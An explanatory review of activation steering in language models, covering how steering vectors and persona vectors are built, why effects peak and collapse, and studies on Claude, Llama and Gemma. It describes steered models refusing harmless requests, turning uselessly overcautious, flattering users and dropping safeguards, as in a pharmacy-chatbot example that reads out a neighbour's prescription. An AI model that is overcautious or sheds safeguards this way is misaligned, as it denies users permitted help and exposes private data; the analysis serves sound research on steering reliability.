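# When Steering a Language Model Too Far Toward a Good Trait Does Harm

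## How steering works and how it goes too far

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without changing its training or the prompt. It alters the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes on the way from a prompt to an answer. Usually, software adds one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, at a chosen point in the computation. Researchers have built steering vectors for many traits, including sycophancy, humour, calm and conscientiousness. A single number, the steering strength, sets how much of the vector is added. As the strength increases, the effect peaks and then collapses. Well before the collapse, a model can start to refuse harmless requests, flatter its users or drop some of its safeguards.

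Steering requires access to a model's internals, so it began as a laboratory technique, but it has moved toward products. In June 2026, the first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 listed steering vectors among the methods for a hidden safeguard that would make the model less helpful for building frontier language models. Within 48 hours, Anthropic replaced that plan with a visible switch to an older model, as Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

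### Layers, the residual stream and the steering vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that many steering studies use, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds it to the current vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process with that token added to the text. Because each layer receives the whole running total, anything added at layer 13 affects everything that layers 14 to 32 compute.

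Steering rests on the hypothesis that many traits correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space of vectors. The standard way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another. For caution it goes as follows:

1. Collect two sets of responses, one cautious and one incautious, preferably to the same questions.
2. Run each response through the model and record the activation h at one chosen layer.
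3. Average the activations over the cautious set, and separately over the incautious set.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the steering vector v.

With only two numbers per activation, the cautious average might be (4, 1) and the incautious average (1, 1), which gives v = (3, 0). Subtracting mostly cancels out what the two sets have in common, such as the language or the topic, but other differences remain. If the cautious responses are also longer and more formal, the "caution" vector will also include length and formality.

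Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the intervention itself in one line:

h ← h + αv

Here α is the steering strength. At α = 0 nothing changes, and a negative α pushes the model away from the trait. The software repeats the addition at each token of the answer, and in some studies at each token of the prompt too. The operator must also choose the layer. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) scanned every layer of four models for seven behaviours. The best layers were between about a third and a half of the way up in three of the models, and nearer two thirds in the fourth, Qwen2.5 7B.

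### Persona vectors and sparse autoencoder features

Writing hundreds of contrasting responses by hand is slow. In 2025 Chen and colleagues automated the work and called the resulting steering vector for a character trait a persona vector. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes their method. For each trait, a strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions to the model), with one prompt in each pair asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. It also writes a scoring guide and forty questions likely to bring out the trait, half for building the vector and half for testing it later. The target model answers each of the twenty vector-building questions ten times under each prompt, giving 1,000 responses for the trait and 1,000 for its opposite. Another model then judges the responses and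 discards those that don't match their prompt. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows the same procedure, keeps a response only if the judge gives it at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the trait and for coherence. The persona vector is the average activation of the trait responses minus that of the opposite responses, with each response's activation averaged over its tokens.

The recipe scales to many traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied it to 53, and *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used a similar pipeline for 240. But the recipe depends on the model playing the part. When Zeng and colleagues asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to play an evil character, it refused, so they had no positive examples to average.

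The other common way to find directions is to start from the activations and look for traits afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Because only a few can be active at once, many of these directions, called features, match something a person can name. Researchers label them by looking at the text that activates them. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes steering with a feature by adding a constant amount of its direction to the residual stream, which is the same formula with a different v.

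The best-known example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activated on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic turned the feature up, the model began to talk about the bridge. For 24 hours in 2024, the public could chat with this version, which Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* presents as a research demonstration.

### Projection and natural range

The projection measures where an activation lies along the direction, so it can be used to tell how far a push has gone. It is the dot product of h and the unit vector, which is v divided by its own length so that its length becomes 1. The dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. In the two-number example, the unit vector is (1, 0), so the projection is just the first number, 4 for the average cautious response and 1 for the average incautious one.

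In ordinary use, an unsteered model's projections vary over a spread called the natural range. They might be higher when the conversation is about medicines and lower when it is about card games. Suppose the projections follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so that about 95% of them fall between 0 and 4. If the steering vector has length 3, steering with α = 2 gives a push of 6 and moves the mean from 2 to 8, six standard deviations above normal. Even an activation whose projection started at 0 ends at 6, a level the unsteered model would exceed only about once in tens of thousands of tokens. A push of 1 would move the mean to 3 and leave about 84% of projections below 4.

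A fixed push adds the same amount wherever an activation starts. If a question about overdoses has already raised the projection to 4, a push of 1 takes it to 5, which is outside the range, even though the same push caused no problem elsewhere. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) therefore describes a method that moves activations to a set target instead of by a set amount. The target is the mean projection of the good examples plus a chosen number of standard deviations, and the method moves only activations on the wrong side of a boundary. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues use, also leaves an activation unchanged until its projection passes a limit.

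The projection reduces the several thousand numbers in an activation to one, and that number can be ordinary even when the full activation is not. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt can bring a model to exactly the internal state that steering produces. There are only countably many prompts, so they lead to only countably many points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of those points almost never gives another. The theorem holds however weak or strong the steering is, so it doesn't help find where harm starts. But it does mean that "within the natural range" can describe only the model's position along one direction.

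### Why raw strengths do not compare

The same steering strength can mean very different things in two studies, partly because the vectors differ in length. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, shrink each vector to length 1 and add it at eight neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Zeng and colleagues don't rescale the vector, so a strength of 1 means the full distance between the average response with the trait and the average response without it. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports usable strengths of 8 to 14 for sparse autoencoder features in Llama and 200 to 1,200 in Google's Gemma, and attributes most of the difference to how the two sets of features were scaled.

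The other reason is the size of the activations. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured the average length of residual stream activations at five layers in three models. Between the first and last of these layers, the average grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. At each layer, it was 4.8 to 20.1 times as large in GPT-J and Pythia as in Llama. The same push therefore has a larger relative effect on shorter activations. For example, a push of length 6 is 30% of the length of an activation of length 20, but only 2% of the length of one of length 300.

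Dividing by the typical length deals with both problems. Raj defines a relative strength

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

where ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector as added and r is the average length of unsteered activations at that layer. The push of 6 then has a relative strength of 0.3 in the model with short activations and 0.02 in the other. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) goes a little further and scales each addition to the length of the very activation it alters.

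Relative strength (η) makes steering strengths comparable, but it doesn't show whether they are safe. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model toward fear, activations had average lengths of about 244 to 391, while the fear directions had lengths of 33 to 59. A push as long as the activation would have been roughly seven times larger than any contrast in the data, and the study rejected that scale as likely to produce degenerate text. A small η can also move an activation outside its natural range. Most of an activation's length comes from things unrelated to the trait, so a push of 2% of that length can still be six standard deviations along the trait direction. Reporting both the relative strength and the number of standard deviations would make a study's results easier for others to use.

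### A trait is not its direction

A steering vector's name describes how someone made it, but adding the vector often either fails to produce the named trait or changes other behavior too.

Some steering directions barely distinguish the trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) projected examples with and without a behaviour onto the line between the two groups' averages. The groups were clearly separated for behaviours that steer well but overlapped for those that steer badly, where a high projection was weak evidence that the behaviour was present.

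In other cases, steering moves the projection but barely changes the behaviour. Zeng and colleagues tested nine "default" traits of task-oriented work, including "ethical" and "curious", which both of their models already showed strongly. The largest steering strength raised the average score by 3.78 points out of 100 in Qwen3-8B and 2.42 in gpt-oss-20b. The gains were small partly because a trait had to score at least 70 before steering to count as a default, which limited how much it could rise. But by calculation, the activations still moved much further along the direction than the behaviour did.

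Steering can also change a different behaviour from the one intended. Anthropic's researchers found that a feature for anti-abortion views changed the model's choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration. They had picked the features by the text that activates them, and saw no inherent reason why that should match the features' effects on the output.

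The natural range of a direction therefore cannot be used as the safe range of a trait, which is the interval within which measured behaviour stays acceptable. A model may become too cautious while its projection onto the direction is still within the natural range.

### Breakdown, excess and side effect

Imagine a pharmacy that runs a chatbot and steers it toward caution. A customer asks whether to take ibuprofen with food.

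In a breakdown, the bot replies "Careful the careful dose with careful food the the". The model has lost fluency. In milder cases, it may lose knowledge or reasoning ability while still writing grammatically. A strong enough push toward cheerfulness could do the same, so the damage has little to do with caution itself.

In a case of excess, the model still works but is too cautious. The bot says in perfect English that it cannot discuss medicines or meals and that the customer should see a doctor before eating.

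In a side effect, steering produces the right level of caution about medicines but also changes some other behaviour. The bot answers the customer's question well, with a sensible warning about stomach trouble. But when the customer then asks what a neighbour has been prescribed, the bot reads out the record, which it would have refused to do without steering.

The three call for different repairs. A weaker push may cure the first two, while a side effect may need a different vector. Three measurements help to tell them apart, and this is roughly what one would expect of each:

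| Harm | Coherence score | Position along the direction | Same model, merely prompted to show the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Falls | Usually far outside the natural range | Stays fluent |
| Excess | Stays high | Near the upper end of the range or past it | Fails in the same way |
| Side effect | Stays high | Anywhere, even mid-range | Often does not fail |

A coherence score rates how fluent and sensible the output is, and usually comes from another language model. It catches garbled replies but can miss a decline in arithmetic when the model stays fluent. Raj chose steering strengths that kept losses on three standard tests of knowledge and common sense within three percentage points, then tried the same settings on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in the choice. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. The loss was statistically clear in only 14 of the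 56 conditions, so the average should be treated with caution, but coherence scores still need to be supplemented with tests of ability.

Position along the direction is weaker evidence of why a failure occurred. Distance alone may explain a failure at six standard deviations, but not a failure at one. Otherwise, the projection can't be used to tell whether a failure comes from too much of the trait or from a side effect, because both can occur at any point where the model still writes well.

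Comparing the steered model with a prompted one is the best way to tell whether the harm comes from too much of the trait or from the vector. If a bot told to be very cautious also refuses to discuss ibuprofen, the problem is that much caution, however it is produced. If the prompted bot is just as cautious but keeps the neighbour's record private, the vector is the more likely cause. Li and colleagues found such a case on Llama 3.1 8B. A conscientious, agreeable persona was among the safest when they prompted for it and the least safe when they steered toward it, even after they matched how strongly the persona showed. Without that matching, the steered model may be less safe only because it shows more of the trait.

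Prompts have side effects too. In a small comparison on abortion and immigration, Anthropic's researchers found that prompting affected the neighbouring topic about as much as feature steering did, which suggests that some side effects come from associations inside the model and would appear with either method. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) imitates prompting by computing a separate steering strength for each activation. Among methods that steer at a single layer, this brought out the traits markedly better than a constant strength did. So when a steered model fails and a prompted one does not, the problem may be that steering adds the same amount of the direction everywhere, rather than the direction itself.

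## Why the effect of steering peaks and then collapses

A language model's probabilities for the next token always add up to 1, so when steering raises the probability of some tokens, it has to lower that of others. As the steering gets stronger, a handful of tokens end up with nearly all the probability. This explains much of the rise and collapse in steering's effect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out the mathematics for a simplified language model, then checked it on eleven real ones. Their theory explains breakdown fairly well but explains little about excess or side effects.

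### A simplified language model

The simplified model's vocabulary is split into concepts, which are non-overlapping sets with the same number of tokens. One example in the paper has nine tokens and three concepts: lowercase letters, capitals and Greek letters. A context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one concept, so "aab" is a lowercase context. The next token's probabilities depend only on the context's concept. Any token can come next, but each is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of another.

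This kind of model has no layers, and training picks a vector h for each context directly. A matrix W turns h into one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. The design comes from earlier work, including *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), which found that contexts followed by similar sets of words get increasingly similar vectors during training. This helps explain why averaging over many contexts can pick out a concept.

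The theory also assumes perfect training, in which the model's probabilities exactly match the frequencies in its data. This is realistic on a small dataset, where ordinary training reached a loss of 1.3318 and the lowest possible was 1.3317. The other assumptions are harder to defend because, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge, real text mixes concepts and a trait such as caution is not a list of words. But these assumptions let them derive an exact formula for the effect of steering.

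### How steering reweights tokens

The formula needs one number for each token z, its log-odds M(z). This measures how much likelier the token is in the positive contexts, which show the target concept, than in the negative ones:

M(z) = average of log p(z | c) over positive contexts − average of log p(z | c) over negative contexts

Here p(z | c) is the probability of z after context c, and the logarithm is natural. A token with M = 2 is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely in text with the trait, while a token with M = 0 is equally likely in both kinds of text. Under the assumptions above, M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

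The steering vector v is the usual difference between two averages, this time of the vectors h. Three steps lead from there to the formula:

1. The scores are W times h, so adding αv to h adds α times Wv to the scores. Wv is the average score in the positive contexts minus the average score in the negative ones.
2. In a perfectly trained model, a token's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that all tokens share. Steering therefore adds αM(z) to the score of token z, plus another shared constant.
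3. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, which turns the added αM(z) into a multiplier, exp(αM(z)). The shared constants cancel when softmax divides by the total.

The steered probability is then

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over every token z′ in the vocabulary. In other words, steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 again. This formula depends only on perfect training, not on the tidy division into concepts.

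Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot must choose its next word from "danger" (probability 0.1, M = 2), "careful" (0.3, M = 1) and "fine" (0.6, M = −1). At α = 1, the three products are 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, 0.3 × e ≈ 0.82 and 0.6 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.22. Dividing each by their total, about 1.78, gives new probabilities of 0.42, 0.46 and 0.12. The table repeats the calculation for other strengths. Its last column gives the increase in loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text.

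| α | "danger" | "careful" | "fine" | Both cautious words | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 6.15 |

The probability of "careful" rises and then falls, even though its multiplier keeps growing, because the multiplier for "danger" grows faster. By α = 4, the multiplier is about 55 for "careful" and almost 3,000 for "danger". Strong steering favors the word that best separates cautious text from incautious text, which may not be a good word to use.

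Suppose all the negative contexts in the simplified model belong to one opposite concept. The formula then implies that steering one of these contexts with α = 1 produces exactly the predictions the model would make in a context of the target concept. At α = 2, the model favours the target concept more than it would after any text in its training data. Strengths above 1 are therefore an extrapolation, but real models don't follow the formula closely enough for 1 to serve as a general limit.

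### Why a single token peaks

The rate at which a token's probability changes is

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − M̄(α))

where M̄(α) is the average log-odds of all tokens, weighted by their steered probabilities. A token gains while its own log-odds are above the average and loses once the average has overtaken it.

The average always rises as steering strength increases, because steering moves probability toward tokens with higher log-odds. It climbs from the lowest M in the vocabulary, at very negative strengths, to the highest M, at very positive ones. It passes each value in between exactly once, so nearly every token has exactly one peak. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probability always rises, and those with the lowest M, whose probability always falls. In the example, the average starts at −0.1 and reaches 1 at α ≈ 0.83, where the probability of "careful" peaks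 at 0.47.

The average passes low values before high ones, so tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that there should be a useful middle range, where the target concept already dominates but several words are still likely. This range depends on the prompt because the average starts at a different value in each context. In a context that is already cautious, "careful" may be close to its peak before any steering.

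### The S-shaped rise of the target concept

Adding up the probabilities of all tokens in the target concept gives a total F, which behaves differently from its parts. It changes at the rate

dF/dα = F · (1 − F) · (average M inside the concept − average M outside it)

The gap in the last bracket is always positive for the target concept, so F always rises with α. F rises slowly when it is near 0, because there is little to multiply, and when it is near 1, because there is little left to take from other concepts. This makes the curve S-shaped, though somewhat stretched or squeezed because the gap varies with α.

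For a rare behaviour, the flat start can be misleading, because someone raising the strength in small steps would see little change at first and then a large one. If the gap stayed at 2, a concept with a starting probability of 0.1% would reach about 13% at α = 2.5, 50% at α ≈ 3.5 and 89% at α = 4.5.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derived an S-shaped curve in another way. They treat a trait as a hypothesis to which the model assigns some probability. Steering adds to the log-odds of that hypothesis in proportion to its strength, and examples of the trait in the prompt add more. They fitted this formula to Llama 3.1 8B's answers to yes-or-no questions about five personas, including a psychopath and a narcissist. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated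 with the model's answers at 0.98. The fit covered strengths from −3 to 3 for three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Beyond some point the pattern broke down, which they attribute to activations leaving the region where the theory applies.

Because the two influences add up, a prompt full of examples can bring a model close to the steep part of the curve, where a small increase in steering has a large effect. The setting also changes how much steering is needed. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured the strength that gives half of the full effect, first in single-turn chat and then with the same model as a tool-using agent. For Gemma 3 12B, this halfway strength was only 62% as high in the agent as in chat. In one test of Qwen2.5 7B it fell from 33.0 to 20.6, while in Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 4.8 to 5.9. The theorem allows such shifts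 because the curve's position depends on the context, but it covers one context at a time and doesn't predict their size or direction. An operator who chooses a strength in chat could easily steer too strongly when using it in an agent.

At large positive α, the probabilities of other concepts fall toward zero, because all the probability goes to the tokens with the highest log-odds, and those belong to the target concept. This contradicts the paper's text, where a concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest log-odds "converges back to its unsteered value". In the theorem, the change in such a concept's probability converges to minus its starting probability, which leaves it at zero, and the proof confirms this. Some other concepts may gain probability first. In a reckless context, for instance, a neutral word with M = 0 starts above the average, and its probability rises until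 the average passes zero. An earlier theory by Park, Choe and Veitch predicted that other concepts would stay constant, which may be nearly true at modest strengths for concepts that have little to do with the steering vector.

F never falls, so the collapse must show up in some other measure. At α = 4 in the example, cautious words have almost all the probability, but 95% of it belongs to "danger". Steering would look completely successful to anyone counting cautious words, but the number of useful cautious answers would peak somewhere near α = 1 and then decline.

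### The cost on ordinary text

The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is its loss, or cross-entropy: the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next. A confident, correct prediction adds almost nothing, while a surprise adds a lot. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that for small α, steering raises the loss on the training data by approximately

½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of the log-odds across the tokens the unsteered model would produce, averaged over contexts. In the three-word example, the mean of M is −0.1 and the mean of M² is 1.3, so the variance is 1.3 − 0.01 = 1.29 and the loss rises by about 0.645α².

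When α is near zero, steering raises the loss only slightly. At α = 0.1 the loss rises by less than 0.01, while the combined probability of the two cautious words rises from 0.40 to about 0.46. Doubling α roughly doubles that gain but quadruples the increase in loss. The approximation holds only near zero. At α = 4 it gives 10.3, but the true value is 6.15.

The amount of damage also depends on the vector. If the positive and negative examples differ in many ways, M varies widely across tokens, and even a little steering does a lot of damage. Two vectors with the same effect on caution could therefore do quite different amounts of damage.

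Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe their work as the first theoretical analysis of steering strength, but Wolf, Wies and colleagues had already proved bounds of much the same shape in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024). They assumed that steering separates good answers from bad ones in the last layer, and that for unrelated questions it acts as random noise on the scores. From these assumptions they derived an S-shaped lower limit on the desired behaviour and an upper limit on the chance of a correct answer. Near zero strength, the upper limit falls with the square of the strength. In Llama 2 13B, a strength of 2.5 turned the behaviour they measured from mostly bad to mostly good, with a fairly modest loss of correct answers. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) had also reported both curves from experiments, along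 with a collapse into "gibberish" at high strengths. The newer theorems give exact formulas instead of bounds, and are derived for the kind of steering vector that most people use.

Theories with different assumptions predict the same shape, which is some reason to trust it. In practice, the first bit of steering does the least harm for the benefit it brings.

### Whether steering always makes a model worse

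Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that "steering necessarily degrades global performance". Here, "global performance" means the average loss on the model's training data, and the result depends on the model already fitting that data perfectly. Such a model's loss is at a minimum, so a small step in any direction increases it.

If the fit is imperfect, or the text is of some special kind, the loss has a slope at α = 0. This slope is the average M under the model's predictions minus the average M of the words that actually occur, by the same derivation. When the text shows more of the trait than the model predicts, the slope is negative, and a small push toward the trait improves the predictions. Suppose the true frequencies of "danger", "careful" and "fine" in some set of conversations are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, while the model still predicts 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The slope is then −0.1 − 0.2 =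 −0.3. Steering with α = 0.2 lowers the loss by about 0.03, but at α = 0.5 the squared term outweighs the linear gain, and the loss is about 0.02 higher than without steering.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) report a result consistent with this explanation in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They steered GPT-2 XL with a "weddings" vector and measured how well it predicted sentences from 300,000 web documents, half of which mentioned weddings or marriage. Steering improved the model's predictions on the wedding-related text and left them about as good on the rest.

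Steering can also improve performance on tasks. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) tried strengths from 0 to 0.5 on a small Llama model, using the GSM8K mathematics problems and a set of common-sense questions. On both, accuracy rose with moderate steering and started to drop at 0.5. The theorem doesn't cover accuracy, so these results don't contradict it, but they do rule out reading it to mean that any steering makes a model worse at everything. Steering can help where the unsteered model has too little of something, but only up to a point, because the harm grows with the square of α and eventually exceeds any gain that grows in proportion to α.

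### Why the prompt stops mattering

In the simplified model, the scores grow without limit as α increases. A real transformer behaves differently because it normalises its activations, rescaling the vector to a standard length before each layer's computations and again before the final scores. After rescaling, only the vector's direction affects the result.

If software adds αv at some layer, the vector that reaches the end of the model is

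h + αv + R(α)

where h is the original activation and R(α) collects everything that the later layers add. Each of those layers works on a normalised input, so what it adds stays within fixed limits, however large α becomes. The term αv has no such limit. For very large α it swamps the other two, and the final normalisation then removes its length. All that remains is the direction of v, which is the same for every prompt.

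An example with two numbers per activation shows this. Suppose one prompt gives the activation (2, 5), another gives (2, −5), and v = (3, 0). For simplicity, we ignore R and scale each vector to length 1. Without steering, the vectors are (0.37, 0.93) and (0.37, −0.93), which the model can easily tell apart. At α = 2 they are (0.85, 0.53) and (0.85, −0.53). At α = 100 they are roughly (1, 0.02) and (1, −0.02), so the part that depends on the user's question has almost vanished.

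At that extreme, the model draws every token from one fixed set of probabilities. Taimeskhanov and colleagues listed some of the most likely tokens at α = 200. The tokens for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", those for optimism included "cheerful" and "someday", and those for sycophancy included "brilliant" and "impeccable". So the gibberish tends to be on topic, like the pharmacy bot's "careful the careful dose". The fixed probabilities also explain why the loss levels off in real models, whereas it would keep climbing in the simplified model.

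*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation that covers the onset of harm, which limits at infinity don't show. It proposes that training confines activations to a limited region, and that later layers can reliably process only activations in or near it. On this account, weak steering keeps activations close to the region, but strong steering pushes them so far out that later layers start to process them incorrectly.

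The tests used Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, with pairs of answers in which one showed the trait and the other showed its opposite. As steering strength increased, the log-odds of the first answer over the second rose in a straight line at first, then flattened. The combined probability of the two answers, a stand-in for the model's ability to produce sensible text, was highest near zero strength and fell on either side. Curves based on the idea usually explained more than 95% of the variation in these measurements. But the curves have several adjustable parameters, with separate ones for positive and negative strengths. None of these directly measures how far an activation has strayed, so the close fit is better evidence for the shape of the effect than for its proposed cause.

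The two explanations are compatible. Normalisation guarantees that the output becomes independent of the prompt when steering is strong enough, but leaving the usual region could cause damage at much lower strengths. A good test would compare pushes of equal length that follow the region with ones that leave it. If Xu and colleagues are right, the pushes that follow the region should do less harm. They also found very similar curves when they scaled up changes to the model's weights instead of adding a vector, so the trade-off doesn't seem to be specific to activation steering.

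### Checks on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on models from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They steered toward twelve concepts, which included traits such as joy, optimism, sycophancy and evil, and topics such as mathematics and medicine. For each steering vector, they used 500 passages that expressed the concept and 500 that did not.

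The results mostly matched the single-token prediction. For each model and concept, most of the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200 rose in probability to a peak and then fell as steering strength increased, while a few kept rising. Steering only the last token of the prompt produced the same pattern, as did building the vectors from just ten passages of each kind. One weakness is that the test covers only the tokens that were most likely at an extreme strength, which leaves out nearly all of the vocabulary.

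The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens come to dominate. It predicts the ones with the highest log-odds. This held for steering at the last layer, but generally not at intermediate layers, where most steering takes place. The later layers transform the steering vector's effect in ways that the simplified model leaves out. Steering at early layers was even more erratic, and the dominant tokens often had nothing to do with the concept.

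To test the predicted S-shaped curve, the researchers sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as "more often true than false". The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and less consistent in Llama 2 than in other models. In some cases, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens, and the output degenerated before the concept appeared consistently.

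Part of the mismatch came from the judge. Steering Gemma 3 1B toward evil produced a curve that rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came largely from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A stricter prompt with counterexamples removed most of it. Under the original instructions, any word linked to the concept counted as expressing it, even in a sentence that made no sense. The S-shaped curves therefore measure how often the concept turns up, including in gibberish.

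A measure that excludes incoherent output did collapse in one of Pinto's tests, which used OLMo 2 7B as an agent. The effect of steering reached 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, after coherence had broken down. A standard curve fitted to those points put the halfway strength at 37, beyond the peak. Pinto discarded the result, although it would have been the largest upward shift in the study.

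The prediction about loss held best. On a million tokens of ordinary web text, every model's loss was lowest near α = 0, rose on both sides and levelled off at large strengths. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, also fell as steering toward evil grew stronger. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so it is still unknown how well the curves describe much larger models.

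### What the theory leaves out

The theory can help find the strength at which output degenerates, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest using it as an upper limit when searching for a good setting. But more of the target concept always counts as success in the theory, so it can't identify the point where a cautious answer becomes a useless one. A pharmacy bot that tells every customer to see a doctor may still use varied, grammatical sentences that depend on the question. Its loss on ordinary web text may have barely changed, so by every measure in the theory, it could be in the useful middle range.

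The simplified model also mostly can't explain side effects, because it assumes that concepts don't overlap. No token can belong to both warmth and flattery, and no context can call for both caution about medicines and discretion about a neighbour's prescriptions. But the reweighting formula hints at how side effects could arise, because it gives more weight to every token that is more common in the positive examples, even if the token is unrelated to the trait. If a caution vector also encodes formality, the multipliers for formal words grow exponentially as steering gets stronger, just as those for cautious words do.

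Finally, the theorems describe one token at a time. In a complete answer, a slightly overcautious opening makes further caution more likely, so a steering strength that looks moderate for a single token may be excessive over a few paragraphs. Only tests on complete answers can show whether it is.

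## What strong steering does to fluency, knowledge and reasoning

Researchers measure breakdown by steering a model at several strengths and giving it the same tests each time. Weak steering usually does little damage, but beyond a certain strength the model's answers get worse quickly. That strength depends on the model, the vector, and how many layers and tokens are steered.

### A shared band in Claude 3 Sonnet

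Anthropic ran one of the early systematic tests in October 2024. It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse autoencoder features, most related to social bias or politics and a few to traits such as empathy and "safety consciousness". It tried nine strengths between −20 and 20, and measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Accuracy changed little at strengths between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range, in some cases until the model was unusable.

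The limits were about the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. This may be because breakdown depends mostly on how far steering moves the activations, and much less on what the direction represents. The limits are rough, since the nine strengths tested were five units apart on average and each accuracy figure came from only ten sampled answers per question. Limits expressed as raw strengths also don't carry over to other models.

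Durmus and colleagues (2024) give an example from either side of the limit in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*. They asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while steering with a feature for awareness of gender bias. Without steering, the model gave six completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At a strength of 5, it gave one completion, with "she", and added a comment about nursing being a historically female profession. At 12, it ignored the sentence and wrote about the shortage of men in elementary school teaching. Most of that answer was still grammatical, so the model failed at the task before its grammar broke down.

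Inside the band, the same feature changed behaviours that MMLU doesn't measure. As the strength rose from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score on BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, went up by 10%. Its age bias score went up by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily activate on text about age. Other features had welcome effects. For example, raising a feature for "multiple perspectives" from 0 to 5 cut age bias by 17% and left accuracy on BBQ about the same. A steering limit based on knowledge tests can therefore prevent breakdown but may still allow side effects.

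### An inverted U across fifty behaviours

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested how stronger steering affects the trait itself. They built vectors for 50 behaviours, from typing in capital letters to imitating Marie Curie, and added them at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B with strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. As strength increased, the trait score typically rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength, then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and were close to zero at the highest strengths.

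Different kinds of behaviour peaked at different steering strengths. Stock characters, such as pirates and vegan advocates, and features of style and format reached high scores at modest strengths. Personality traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, and misaligned behaviours, such as deception, reached lower peaks and declined sooner. Imitations of public figures did worst and lost quality early. A few behaviours, mostly formatting, kept improving as the steering got stronger.

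An operator can't easily predict where the peak will be. The gap between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with how well a vector worked (−0.045). For the vegan persona, building the vector from more examples allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed, probably because averaging over them removes noise that would otherwise push the model in irrelevant directions.

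The theory's S-shaped curve never falls because the concept's words count even when they appear in nonsense. A judge such as GPT-4.1 mostly gives credit for answers that express the trait recognisably to a reader. Suppose that at four increasing strengths, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% of answers contain the trait, while 98%, 90%, 55% and 10% are readable. If the two are independent, multiplying them gives the share of answers that are both, which is about 10%, 45%, 50% and 10%, an inverted U.

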